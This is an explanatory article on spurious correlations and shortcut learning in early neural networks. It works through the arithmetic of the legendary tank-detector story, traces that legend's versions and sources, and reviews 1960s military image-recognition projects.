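# Spurious Correlations and Unreliable Generalization in Neural Networks before 2012

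## How a network can pass its tests by learning the wrong thing

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as photographs with a tank or photographs without one. In machine learning, a training program derives the rule for doing this from examples that people have labelled, and the rule may rest on something those people never had in mind. A network meant to find tanks may respond to the brightness of the sky, which works only as long as dark skies and tanks go together. Researchers worried about this long before 2012, when a deep neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin and much of the field turned to such networks. It is less clear how much real evidence they had by then.

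### Fitting a classifier and testing it

A classifier gets its parameters from a set of labelled examples called the training set. The simplest case is the perceptron, an early trainable network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Its input is a list of numbers called features, which for a photograph are perhaps the brightness of each pixel. The perceptron multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "tank" if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights are the parameters, and they start out arbitrary, so the first outputs are arbitrary too. The training program then goes through the examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong output, raising the total if the perceptron missed a tank and lowering it if the perceptron output "tank" when there was none.

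Later networks stack many such units in layers. The support vector machine, a classifier that was standard in computer vision in the 2000s but is not a neural network, finds its parameters by a different calculation. But all of these methods learn from inputs and labels, and the training set contains no description of what makes something a tank.

A rule can fit its training set perfectly and still fail on new data. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with two students who prepare for an exam from old papers. One memorizes every answer, and the other learns patterns that give the right answer 90% of the time. If the exam reuses old questions, the memorizer scores 100% and the other student 90%. On new questions, the memorizer has no answers to recall, while the other student may well still score 90%.

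People who build classifiers hold out part of their data as a test set and measure accuracy on it only after training. If accuracy is high on the training set but much lower on the test set, the classifier has overfitted, meaning it has learned patterns that occur by chance in the training examples. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

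The reasoning behind the trick is statistical. Write *P* for the process that produces pairs of inputs *x* and labels *y*, and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The quantity of interest is the average penalty over everything *P* could produce:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows *P*. The average penalty over held-out examples is a fair estimate of it, because the rule *f* was fixed before it was tested on them. The training set doesn't give a fair estimate, because *f* depends on it. *P* stands for whatever process produced the collection, so the held-out estimate applies to later use only if the same process produces the later cases. Boston University's *Generalization* course notes list some ordinary ways this can fail: a new sensor, a new year, or a new population.

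### The tank story in numbers

According to a much-repeated story, researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on photographs of forest, some with camouflaged tanks and some without, and it then correctly classified every new photograph they tested it on. When the Pentagon tested it on its own photographs, the network did no better than chance. Someone eventually noticed that the researchers' photographs of tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead of recognizing tanks.

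*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects many versions of the story, argues that it is probably a legend, but the failure it describes is possible. Suppose researchers have 200 photographs, 100 with tanks on cloudy days and 100 without tanks on sunny days. They train a network on half of each group and hold out the rest for testing. A rule that answers "tank" whenever the picture is dark would classify all 100 training photographs and all 100 held-out photographs correctly.

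Suppose the rule is then tested on 100 new photographs, half of them with tanks, and the weather is now unrelated to whether a tank is present. If 60% of the days were cloudy, 30 of the 50 tank photographs are dark, and the rule classifies those 30 correctly. Of the 50 empty photographs, 30 are also dark and are mistaken for tanks, so the rule gets only the other 20 right. Its total is 50 out of 100. The result is the same for any amount of cloud, because if a fraction *q* of the days is cloudy, the accuracy is 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5.

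| Rule | Training photographs | Held-out photographs | New photographs, weather unrelated to tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize the training photographs, guess on the rest | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Measure brightness | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Recognize tanks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The memorizing rule fails the held-out test. The brightness rule gets 100 out of 100, which a guesser would do with a probability of one in 2^100, so the two groups of photographs do differ in brightness. But the brightness rule and the tank-recognizing rule have different scores only in the last column, and researchers who have only the original 200 photographs cannot fill in that column.

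Brightness here is an unintended cue, a feature the classifier relies on that its builders did not mean it to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the modern term "shortcut learning" for the wider pattern of solving a dataset through unintended cues that fail elsewhere. An older parallel is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was instead responding to small, involuntary changes in its questioner's posture.

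In the 200 photographs, brightness and the presence of a tank both predict the label perfectly, so a network can reach full accuracy using either one. Which one it learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one rule over others that fit the training set equally well. A perceptron that receives raw pixels can measure total brightness by giving every pixel the same weight, but no single set of pixel weights can detect a tank that may appear anywhere in the frame, at any angle, or half behind a tree.

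Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have worked: the shape of the object, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape, so it had learned position. The network was fully connected, with a separate weight for each location in the image. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

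### When the right feature is the less accurate one

Real collections are rarely as clean as the 200 photographs. Suppose brightness matches the label 90% of the time, because a few tanks were out in the sun and a few empty clearings lay under cloud. The learner can also detect tank-like outlines, a feature that reflects the tanks themselves but is right only 85% of the time, because branches hide some tanks and some boulders look like tanks. A learner that picks the more accurate feature takes brightness. The held-out set supports this choice, since brightness is right about 90% of the time there and shape about 85%. Once weather and tanks are unrelated, shape still scores 85% but brightness scores 50%, so the learner does 35 points worse than if it had chosen shape.

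A learner with access to both yes-or-no features gains nothing by combining them. If the features make their errors independently, they disagree on 22 of every 100 photographs, and brightness is right on 13.5 of those and shape on 8.5. The most accurate rule therefore follows brightness when the features disagree. When they agree, it gives their shared answer, so it always gives the same answer as brightness alone.

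Collecting more photographs in the same way also does not help. With 100 training photographs, shape would beat brightness by luck about one time in eight. With 10,000, this would almost never happen, so the learner would be more certain to choose brightness. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about modern image collections, which still offer opportunities for shortcuts despite their greater size. A different mix of photographs would change the outcome. If tanks in sunshine and empty forest under cloud made up 20% of the collection, the accuracy of using brightness would drop to 80% and the learner would choose shape.

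In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly this design. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape matched its label only 75% of the time. Then they coloured every image red or green. Colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training batch and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test batch. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. The same kind of network, given grey images, scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

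A rule that used colour alone would have scored about 85% in training and 10% in the test, so the network relied mostly on colour and a little on other information, some of it probably memorized training images. The test was harsher than the Pentagon's in the story, because Arjovsky and colleagues reversed the correlation, whereas the story only removes it. If colour had been unrelated to the label in the test, a colour rule would have scored 50%. They also created the correlation deliberately, so the experiment is good evidence of what ordinary training does with such data but provides no evidence of how often real collections look like that.

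### Which faults a held-out test can reveal

Four terms overlap in discussions of such failures, and the tank photographs help to keep them apart.

A rule that memorizes its training examples overfits, and a held-out test is the right way to detect this. But the test becomes less reliable when it is reused to choose between classifiers. Builders who try many classifiers and keep the one with the best held-out score are in effect fitting the held-out set too, so *Dive into Deep Learning* advises using a separate validation set for such choices.

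A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but not where the classifier will be used. Arjovsky and colleagues describe it more loosely, as a correlation that nobody expects to hold in the future as it did in the past. Testing on held-out photographs does not expose it, because the same link holds in them. Shuffling a collection before splitting it makes the halves alike, and it discards the record of which examples came from which day, place or photographer. In the coloured-digit experiment, it helped to know which batch each image came from. Colour predicted the label correctly 80% of the time in one batch and 90% in the other, and a training method that looked for links of constant strength across the two reached 66.9% accuracy on the test images, against 17.1% for ordinary training.

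Such correlations have two sources, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water than land birds do, so a classifier could succeed by looking at the background even if the pictures were perfectly representative. Others come from how people gathered the examples, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The weather in the tank photographs is of this second kind, since armies do not generally drive tanks only under cloud. It is an example of dataset bias, a systematic difference between a collection and the part of the world it is meant to represent. Better sampling would remove this bias, but it would not remove the correlation between waterbirds and water. Whether either kind of correlation counts as spurious depends on the classifier's purpose, and the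 brightness rule would be right for a customer who wanted a cloud detector.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in use. In the story, the Pentagon's photographs introduce the shift. Without a shift, a spurious correlation does no visible harm. If the army always photographed tanks under cloud and empty forest in sunshine, the brightness rule would keep scoring 100%. Shift can also do harm without a spurious correlation. A network that had learned what tanks look like from the ground might fail on photographs from the air. A held-out set from the original collection doesn't reveal either problem, because it contains no shift.

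Data leakage occurs when a dataset gives the classifier information about the label that would be absent in real use. If the photographer had pencilled a small T in the corner of every tank print, a classifier that relied on the mark would score perfectly on the held-out prints, which would also be marked, but would fail to recognize tanks in unmarked prints. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a medical example in which the inputs to a model for predicting high blood pressure included whether the patient took drugs for it.

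Leakage can also occur between the training and held-out halves of a collection, which makes the held-out test unreliable even for detecting overfitting. If 40 of the 100 held-out photographs were near-copies of training photographs, taken a second apart, the memorizing rule would get those 40 right and half of the other 60 right by chance. It would score 70% without being able to detect tanks.

Definitions of leakage vary. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) has a definition close to the one above: information about the target that should not legitimately be available. Kapoor and Narayanan's broader definition includes any spurious relationship that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data, so the cloudy tanks would count. Under that definition, they found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields, a figure they regard as a lower bound.

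To detect a spurious correlation, a builder needs cases from outside the original collection. External validation means testing a model on cases from a different place, time or source than its training data. In the tank story, the Pentagon's photographs provide those cases. A cross-dataset test does this with existing collections, by training a model on one and testing it on another that has the same categories. Both tests can miss a spurious correlation that also holds in the new data. If the Pentagon's photographer had also waited for clouds before photographing tanks, the brightness rule would have passed again. The rule would have scored 0 out of 20 on ten photographs of tanks in sunshine and ten of empty forest under cloud, but a builder would have to suspect the weather before thinking to take them.

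## The tank story, its versions and its sources

The tank story has no known first-hand source. The surviving sources are more than twenty retellings, which the writer Gwern Branwen collected in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and an email from a man who believed he had started the story. Most of the tellers don't say where they heard it, and several say they doubt it.

### Dreyfus's three tellings

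The earliest telling with a firm date is in *The Dream Machine*, a five-part television history of computing made by the BBC and the Boston station WGBH and shown on BBC Two in late 1991. (Its American title was *The Machine That Changed the World*.) A version of the tank story comes about 34 minutes into the fourth episode, *The Thinking Machine*. Branwen takes this as a sign that Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, was already telling the story in 1990 or 1991. Plex's listing for the episode includes Dreyfus among the people interviewed.

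Branwen's date for the broadcast, 8 November 1991, seems to be a month too early. A guide to *The Dream Machine* lists the series as running from 17 November to 15 December, and a guide to *The Thinking Machine* dates the fourth episode to 8 December, which fits a weekly schedule. The full interview with Dreyfus would be more useful than the exact date, because he may have told the producers where he got the story. WGBH's archive has put uncut interviews from the series online, such as GBH Openvault's *Interview with Alan Kay* (1990), but apparently not the one with Dreyfus.

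Dreyfus then published the story twice in 1992. "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do", an article he wrote with his brother Stuart, introduces it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). The brothers set it in the early days of the perceptron. The army photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The trained network passed its first test but failed on more pictures of the same wood. In this version, the original pictures showed the tanks in sunshine and the empty wood under cloud, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

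Dreyfus's book of the same year, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, tells the story in nearly the same words. Jeff Kaufman noted in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the book, unlike the article, doesn't use the word "legend" and simply calls the project "one of connectionism's first applications". It isn't clear which text Dreyfus wrote first, so he may have dropped the word from the book or added it to the article. Neither text cites a source.

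In both texts the story supports a philosophical argument. The article concludes that a network must resemble the human brain in size, structure and even upbringing to generalize as people do, and the book concludes that it must share people's common sense. The story illustrates these points equally well whether or not it happened, so Dreyfus had little reason to check it. The book is a revision of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which does not contain the story. That suggests he heard it after 1972, but he may have known it earlier and thought a failed perceptron irrelevant to a book mainly about programs that follow explicit rules.

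Other people remember hearing it before 1991. Chris Brew said in 2017 that he had heard it in 1984, with pigeons in place of neural networks. An anonymous reader told Branwen that a lecturer on a master's course had told it in 1990. These are old memories, but if either is right, Dreyfus was repeating a story that was already circulating, as the word "legend" also implies. If Brew is right, the story may not have begun as one about neural networks.

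### How a doubtful story reached a textbook

In April 1994 Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell used the tank story in a tutorial on neural networks for analysing chemical data, as an example of an unrepresentative training set. Unusually, they gave a source, writing that the BBC science series *Horizon* had discussed the case "some time ago". No one seems to have identified the programme. They may have been thinking of *The Dream Machine*, which the BBC had shown less than three years before, in which case their citation leads back to Dreyfus. Their version also matches Dreyfus's printed ones in putting the tanks in sunshine. Hugh Cartwright's book *Intelligent Data Analysis in Science* (2000) appears to Branwen to quote or closely paraphrase the tutorial's passage.

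That September the computer scientist Fernando Pereira told the story in RISKS, an online digest about the hazards of computing. In his version a US defence contractor trained a network to find tanks, and it spotted even camouflaged ones mostly hidden in vegetation. But it did no better than chance on new images from the client, because the original tank pictures had a very different average brightness from those without tanks. Pereira called the story "possibly apocryphal" and asked whether anyone knew "if this actually happened". He thought the lesson applied to any model that learns from data, not only neural networks.

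*Neural Network Follies* (Fraser, 1998), a web essay, supplied many of the details that later tellers repeat. In its version, set in the 1980s, the Pentagon supposedly wanted a camera on each tank that would warn the crew of hidden enemies. The rest of the plot is familiar. The project used 100 photographs of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone, with half of each group locked in a vault for the first test. The Pentagon, still a little suspicious, commissioned a new set of photographs, on which the results were random. Fraser added that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", since it illustrated how hard it is to understand what a trained network is doing.

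Linda Null and Julia Lobur's textbook *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture* (2003) has no such warning. It told students that the US military had "conducted a research project exactly like" the example it had just explained. The account closely resembles Fraser's. Both have 100 photographs of each kind, with half kept secret, a suspicious Pentagon, random results and a network that relied on the colour of the sky. Both joke that the authorities were now "the proud owner" of an expensive device for telling sunny days from cloudy ones, and then remark that nobody can understand a network with more than a small number of neurons ("a few dozen" for Fraser, 10 to 20 for Null and Lobur). This many similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence. Either the textbook drew on Fraser's essay or both drew on something older, so the textbook is not independent evidence for the story.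 The textbook's third edition still included it.

### What changes between tellings

Other versions change the setting more. Lecture notes for a 2002 computing course at Rice University set the story in the 1991 Gulf War. The version told by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2006) involves plywood tanks, Gordon Rugg's (2007) involves the two sides of the Cold War, and Blay Whitby's (2012) involves a firing range. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version in the 2011 Web of Stories video *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. In 2015 a Reddit user called mantrap2 reported remembering a similar failure in missile guidance from the 1980s.

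| Teller | When | Whose project | What the pictures showed | What the network used | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) | Early days of the perceptron | The army | A wood with and without tanks | Shadows; tanks in sunshine | More pictures of the same wood |
| Goodacre and colleagues (1994) | Not stated | Not stated | Forest with and without tanks | Weather; tanks in sunshine | A new set of pictures |
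| Pereira (1994) | Not stated | A US defence contractor | Scenes with and without tanks | Average brightness | New images from the client |
| Fraser | 1980s | The Pentagon | Trees with and without tanks | Colour of the sky; tanks under cloud | New photographs for the Pentagon |
| Rice lecture (2002) | Gulf War | The US military | Friendly and enemy tanks | Clean publicity shots against blurred spy photographs | Robot tanks fired at everything or nothing |
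| Hayles (2006) | Not stated | The army | Real tanks and plywood cutouts | Clouds | A third set with both in one landscape |
| Rugg (2007) | Not stated | NATO researchers | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun against grey winter steppe | A demonstration for the military |
| Minsky (2011) | Not stated | A US research institution | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Film development; one set slightly darker | Discovery "a few hours later" |
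| Whitby (2012) | Not stated | A research team | A range with and without tanks | Angle of shadows; tanks in the morning | A correct answer for a tank nobody could see |
| mantrap2 (2015) | 1980s | The US Army | NATO tanks in northern Germany | Trees | Tests in the desert |

The weather in each version gives some idea of who copied whom. In Dreyfus's two printed versions, in Goodacre's, and in a 1997 book by Vasant Dhar and Roger Stein, the tanks stand in sunshine and the empty scenes are overcast. The weather is reversed in Fraser's version, in Null and Lobur's, in a 2003 technical report by David Gerhard, and in most later versions in which the network separates tanks from empty landscape by the weather. Someone swapped the sun and the clouds around 1998, and later tellers repeated the change. The pattern fits a few lines of copying, with few or no tellers who knew of the event independently.

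### Overfitting in some versions, distribution shift in others

Branwen points out that the versions also differ in the kind of failure they describe. Two of them describe failures typical of overfitting. In Andrew Ilachinski's version, from a 2001 book on cellular automata, the network learned every image in its database but did no better than chance on images outside the training set. In Dennis Polis's version (2012), the network failed as soon as its builders evaluated it on a different set of photographs.

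Yet both writers blame the light or the weather, and a network that relied on either would have passed an ordinary held-out test. Their explanation works only if the evaluation photographs were taken on different days from the training photographs, which neither writer mentions. This matters because if the network had failed a held-out test, the story, even if true, would be an ordinary case of a test detecting poor generalization.

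Dreyfus, Pereira and Fraser avoid the problem by including two tests. The network passes on held-out pictures and fails on pictures from a later occasion, as it would if it had learned a spurious correlation and then met a distribution shift. One detail in Fraser's version still looks wrong, which is that the network gives random answers to the Pentagon's photographs. If those all came from one day, a network that measured the sky would have given them all the same answer. It would have scored 50%, but nobody would have called the answers random. The Rice version is more consistent on this point, though otherwise one of the least believable, since its robot tanks do nothing on a bright day and fire wildly on a hazy one.

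mantrap2's account has the clearest distribution shift and also the best diagnosis. The guidance system did well on tanks in German forests and badly elsewhere. Other vehicles in the same forests set it off nearly as often as tanks did, while tanks alone on desert ranges did not register. Those two further tests separate the tank from the trees, which a simple drop in accuracy cannot do. But the account is an anonymous comment some thirty years after the event, and it gives no name for the system or for anyone who worked on it.

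In two versions of the story, nobody measures a drop in accuracy. In Minsky's version, the researchers find out about the film, and in Whitby's, they become suspicious when the program correctly answers "tank" for a picture in which a sand dune completely hides the tank.

### Fredkin's recollection

The only person to claim a part in the story was Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. On 26 February 2013 he wrote in an email to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published the passage, that the story of the two pictures of a field, with and without army tanks, "comes from me". He recalled attending a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier where someone gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect the tanks in the picture. At the end of the talk he stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously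 been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned "the difference between a bright picture and a dim picture".

Fredkin recalled an objection from the audience, but he did not name the speaker, the paper or the meeting, or say how the speaker replied or whether anyone checked. His account does not include the second half of the usual story, with its later test, failure and embarrassment. Branwen thinks Fredkin would have heard of any confirmation, because the field was small and he knew many people in it, and would have mentioned it. That seems likely, but the anecdote is only five sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence that there was no confirmation.

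Fredkin's recollection does support a narrower claim. He said he could see the difference in lighting from the audience, so if his memory is right, somebody did present pictures with and without tanks that also differed in brightness. He also spoke of "the picture" with tanks and "the other picture" without them. If he meant this literally, the talk showed only one example of each, and no one in the room could have told from two pictures whether the network had learned to use brightness.

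Fredkin was also recalling the meeting fifty years later. By 2013 the story had been in print for two decades, and he may have filled gaps in his memory from versions he had come across. Like Dreyfus, he says the tanks were in sunshine. The earliest printed versions may derive from his remark, or he may have picked up the detail from one of them. A programme or proceedings from the meeting would help to decide. Branwen suggests that the talk may have presented Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall's work on tanks in aerial photographs, which they published in 1964.

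### Minsky's two perceptrons

Minsky tells two anecdotes in a video that Web of Stories recorded in January 2011, and he had very different grounds for them. The first is about a friend in Italy who had a perceptron, "a big machine", that took pictures as input. The friend gave it musical scores of chorales by Bach and by students at the local conservatory, and trained it to tell Bach's from the students'.

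Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one corner of the page was enough to separate the two groups. One group had a single whole note there, and the other, which he thought was the students', usually had four quarter notes. He told his friend, who checked the data and replied, "You guessed right." The machine could apparently tell the groups apart without responding to musical quality.

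In the tank story, a perceptron at "one of our research institutions", working on a military problem, learned to separate forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from scenes without them, and classified every picture correctly. A few hours later, the researchers discovered that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, making one set of pictures slightly darker, and that the perceptron was only measuring the total amount of light.

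In the first anecdote, Minsky saw the data himself, found the cue and heard his friend confirm it. In the second, he gives no name, institution or date, and he plays no part. Branwen makes the same contrast and concludes that Minsky was repeating the common legend. Tom White recalled in 2017 that Minsky had already told some version to MIT classes around 1997 and had said that the results were classified. Minsky, Fredkin and Dreyfus all taught at MIT at some time, so their tellings may not be independent.

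The Bach anecdote has weaknesses too. Minsky was 83 and describing something that probably happened decades before, and he says first that the notes were in the lower left corner, then the lower right. It is also unclear what the friend checked. Going through the data could show that the corner separates the two groups on every page, but not that the machine used the corner. The friend could have tested that by covering the corners and running the machine again, but Minsky doesn't mention any such test.

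A contemporary record might settle this. The machine may have been one of the PAPA learning machines, which a group of Italian researchers built around 1960 and which were covered in the physics journal *Nuovo Cimento*. *Preliminary experimental results with PAPA no. 2* (Gamba, Palmieri and Sanna, 1962) reported on one machine, and *A new PAPA machine* (Palmieri and Sanna, 1962) described another. The country and the kind of machine fit, but Minsky did not name his friend and neither title mentions music, so the match is a guess.

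### Legend or garbled fact

Branwen argues that the tank story is an urban legend, mainly because it lacks a source. Exaggerated stories about real events can usually be traced to one. For example, the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, proposed that ten people work for two months in the hope of "a significant advance" on one or more problems. In the popular version, they expected a single graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That version is badly distorted, but it can be traced to the proposal. Citations for the tank story end at Dreyfus or another recent retelling.

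He also points out that the story is funny, has a moral, and involves a respected institution. People mostly hear it in classes and conversation, and they pass it on even when they don't believe it. Nearly every detail varies, and some versions are oddly precise about things the teller could not have known. Kaufman had reached a similar view two years before he revised his post. He thought the story appealed to people because it let them feel superior to experts, and he saw that as a reason for suspicion. He also noted that no one had come forward to say what really happened.

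Some of the arguments that the story is a legend are weaker than they look. Legends vary in the telling, but people garble real events too. In 2017, for example, the blogger Evgeniy Nikolaychuk wrote about a network that had learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, as if this had been its builders' mistake. The researchers had in fact trained a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice, and their paper was only a year old and freely available. Kaufman also overlooked Fredkin, who had come forward in 2013, though only as a member of the audience. Kaufman had argued, too, that even the earliest tellers had doubts about an event that could have been only five to ten years old. He withdrew the dating in 2017, after a commenter pointed him to Kanal and Randall's paper and he realized that people had worked on tank recognition much earlier than he thought.

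Even a detailed account from a well-placed source can be wrong. Terrence Sejnowski, a leading neural network researcher, wrote in a 2018 book that Takeo Kanade's 1974 doctoral dissertation described a program that could find a tank in one image but not in others with different lighting. Liu (2024) checked the dissertation for *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* and found only face recognition. Liu also found nothing about tanks in Kanade's list of publications, though Kanade may have mentioned them in a talk that Liu could not obtain. The usual tank story gives even fewer details that could be checked.

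How much the missing source counts against the story depends on how likely a real event was to leave a trace that people could find. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the event happened and that it did not. Let *r* be the chance that, if it happened, a search would have turned up a record. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that it happened is

(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*).

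This comes to about 9% if *r* is 0.9, 33% if *r* is 0.5, and 44% if *r* is 0.2. The even starting odds are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that most of the disagreement is about *r*.

Branwen would put *r* high. He and several others searched for more than five years, and he argues that an army research programme of the period should have left reports, follow-up projects and declassified files over half a century. But they relied mostly on search engines and digitized books, which are a poor way to find typed military reports from the 1960s. The US Army classified the final reports of Kanal's project, the only such project whose leader has described it in print. Researchers also have little reason to write up a mistake they discovered within hours, as in Minsky's version. The value of *r* could easily be below a half for a quick embarrassment inside a laboratory, but it should be much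 higher for Fraser's version, which includes a Pentagon project, a vault and a formal second trial.

The lack of a source therefore counts most against the detailed story, and much less against the vaguer claim that, at some time before 1990, somebody's classifier separated military photographs by their brightness. That claim is quite plausible, because it requires only careless photography and a simple network. The tank story adds little support for it, because people would have kept telling the story whether or not anything like it had happened. An anecdote without a source also doesn't show how often such failures occurred.

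## What archives show about tank recognition in the 1960s

In the early 1960s, American reconnaissance aircraft brought back more film than photo interpreters could examine, so the armed services paid several laboratories to build machines to help screen it. The machines only had to pick out frames that might show a tank or an airfield, so that people could look at those. If a real event lies behind the tank story, it probably happened in one of these projects. The known papers from these projects describe other failures, but not a network that learned the weather. They also show that several of the builders had already thought about brightness.

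### Philco's tank detector

The closest match to the story is a project that Laveen Kanal led at the electronics company Philco in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes at length his account of it from the foreword to a 1991 book on neural networks. In 1962–63, he and his colleagues were looking for a systematic way to design multilayer networks, because the published work on training such perceptrons was "murky indeed". They tried their method on tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army, and Kanal and Neil Randall published the work in 1964.

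The first step reduced each photograph to edges, using an operation called the Laplacian. In its simplest digital form, this replaces the brightness of each point with four times that brightness minus the sum of its four neighbours' brightnesses. If a point and three of its neighbours have brightness 50 and the fourth neighbour has 20, the result is 200 − 170 = 30, which marks an edge. Where the brightness is even, the result is zero. Adding 40 to every brightness leaves the result unchanged, since the same edge then gives 360 − 330 = 30. T. J. Harley, Kanal and three colleagues in the Philco group noted this in a 1962 report that Branwen quotes, writing that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

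The second step was the network, whose design Harley, Kanal and Randall explained in a 1968 paper, "System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening", reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Their example is a patch of ground 12 feet by 25, about the size of a tank with a small border. At a resolution of one foot, the patch has 300 points, so a single threshold unit would need 300 weights. A more flexible rule that also used every pair of points would need about 45,000. The group had few photographs of enemy vehicles, far too few to estimate that many weights.

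The group therefore divided the patch into 27 overlapping blocks of 30 points each. Each block had a threshold unit that voted on whether the block looked like part of a tank, and a final unit combined the 27 weighted votes. Each first-layer unit had only 30 weights, so the group could use the same small set of tanks to estimate the weights for all of them. They used a separate set of examples to set the final unit's weights. They calculated the weights from the statistics of the examples. Rosenblatt's perceptron instead adjusted its weights after each mistake, but the group saw little point in this when all the examples were available at once.

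Harley, Kanal and Randall set stricter standards for testing than many later papers did. A frame covering 1,000 feet by 1,000 feet contains a million possible target positions. The machine would have to check each position for 100 kinds of target in 60 orientations, or six billion decisions per frame. A detector that was right 99.9% of the time on empty ground would raise six million false alarms in a single photograph. They concluded that published results of 90, 95 or even 99.9% usually showed that a technique was unsuitable.

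They also insisted on testing a detector with examples not used in its design, and plotted how much better it scored on its design examples. To show that a detector could find 95% of tanks, they wanted it to find 59 in a row. A detector that fell just short of 95% would have about a 5% chance (0.95^59) of doing this. But if the design and test pictures came from the same flights, a detector could also pass by relying on some accidental feature of those flights.

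According to Kanal, the detector worked "well enough in practice" that the Army agency funding it classified the previously unclassified project's final reports. The group could not publish its results, and the funding it had been promised went to a group working on optical methods. Kanal was describing his own work almost thirty years later, and an army may classify a report for reasons other than success. Still, Branwen found no sign of failure in the 1964 paper or Kanal's recollections, and no mention of a later trial that could have revealed one.

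### Perceptrons at the CIA

Philco had competitors. On 19 and 22 March 1963, staff of the CIA-run National Photographic Interpretation Center attended briefings on two trainable machines. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), a memo of 2 April, summarizes the briefings. Censors removed the names of both developers before releasing the memo.

One machine was the perceptron, which its developers had been applying to photo interpretation and to reading printed characters. The developers were very probably at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where Rosenblatt had invented it. Murray (1961) had reported Navy-funded perceptron experiments on tasks typical of photo interpretation. According to the memo, the Navy could no longer fund the programme after June. The CIA staff thought the research was thorough but slow and wanted it to continue.

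The other machine was Conflex, short for "conditioned reflex computer". Its developer had finished a prototype in November 1962 under an Air Force contract, and impressed the visitors by training it to identify photographs of staff members. The visitors thought this younger group might be the first to produce a practical target recognizer. The memo gives no scores for either machine. It is also unclear whether the demonstration tested Conflex on new photographs. If it didn't, Conflex could have succeeded by memorizing the ones used in training.

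Attached to the memo is a paper called "Design of a Photo Interpretation Automaton", which has more to offer on brightness. It cites Murray for the finding that a simple threshold device could already recognize stylized silhouettes of military objects. The harder problem was to find the objects in a real photograph, where they touch each other, cast shadows and have vague outlines. The proposed system did this before any recognition took place. It drew a square frame around each point and compared the brightness of the point, *A*, with the mean *m* and standard deviation σ of the brightness along the frame. It marked the point as part of an object if

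|*A* − *m*| ≥ *K*σ,

with *K* set to 2 and a fixed minimum difference for very even backgrounds. A uniform lightening of the photograph raises *A* and *m* equally and leaves σ alone, so the same points qualify. The recognizer then received only black shapes on a white ground, and could not have measured the light in the original scene.

Frame size mattered a good deal. In a trial on one photograph, a frame 8 points wide broke the buildings into pieces, and one 32 points wide made them run together. A ramp for launching seaplanes appeared only with the widest frame. The designers chose to run several frame sizes side by side and let the recognizer reject the distorted shapes.

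### Cut film and roll film

These builders worried most that a machine that had learned a target in one orientation and position often missed it in another, which is a simpler failure than a spurious correlation. Experiments at Philco suggested that a tank detector would still recognize a tank turned about three degrees either way, so Harley, Kanal and Randall allowed for 60 orientations. Turning a patch 25 points long by even two and a half degrees moves the points at its end by about one place, so the weights no longer line up with the parts of the tank.

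*Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a contractor's report dated 29 April 1966 and later released by the CIA, says that many laboratories worked with cut film, meaning separate pieces that somebody had selected and mounted, and that while they did, the need to correct for rotation and position was "not evident". On roll film, as it came from an aircraft, targets pointed every way and lay anywhere in the frame. The change from cut film to roll film is what is now called a distribution shift, and a held-out set of cut film would not have revealed it.

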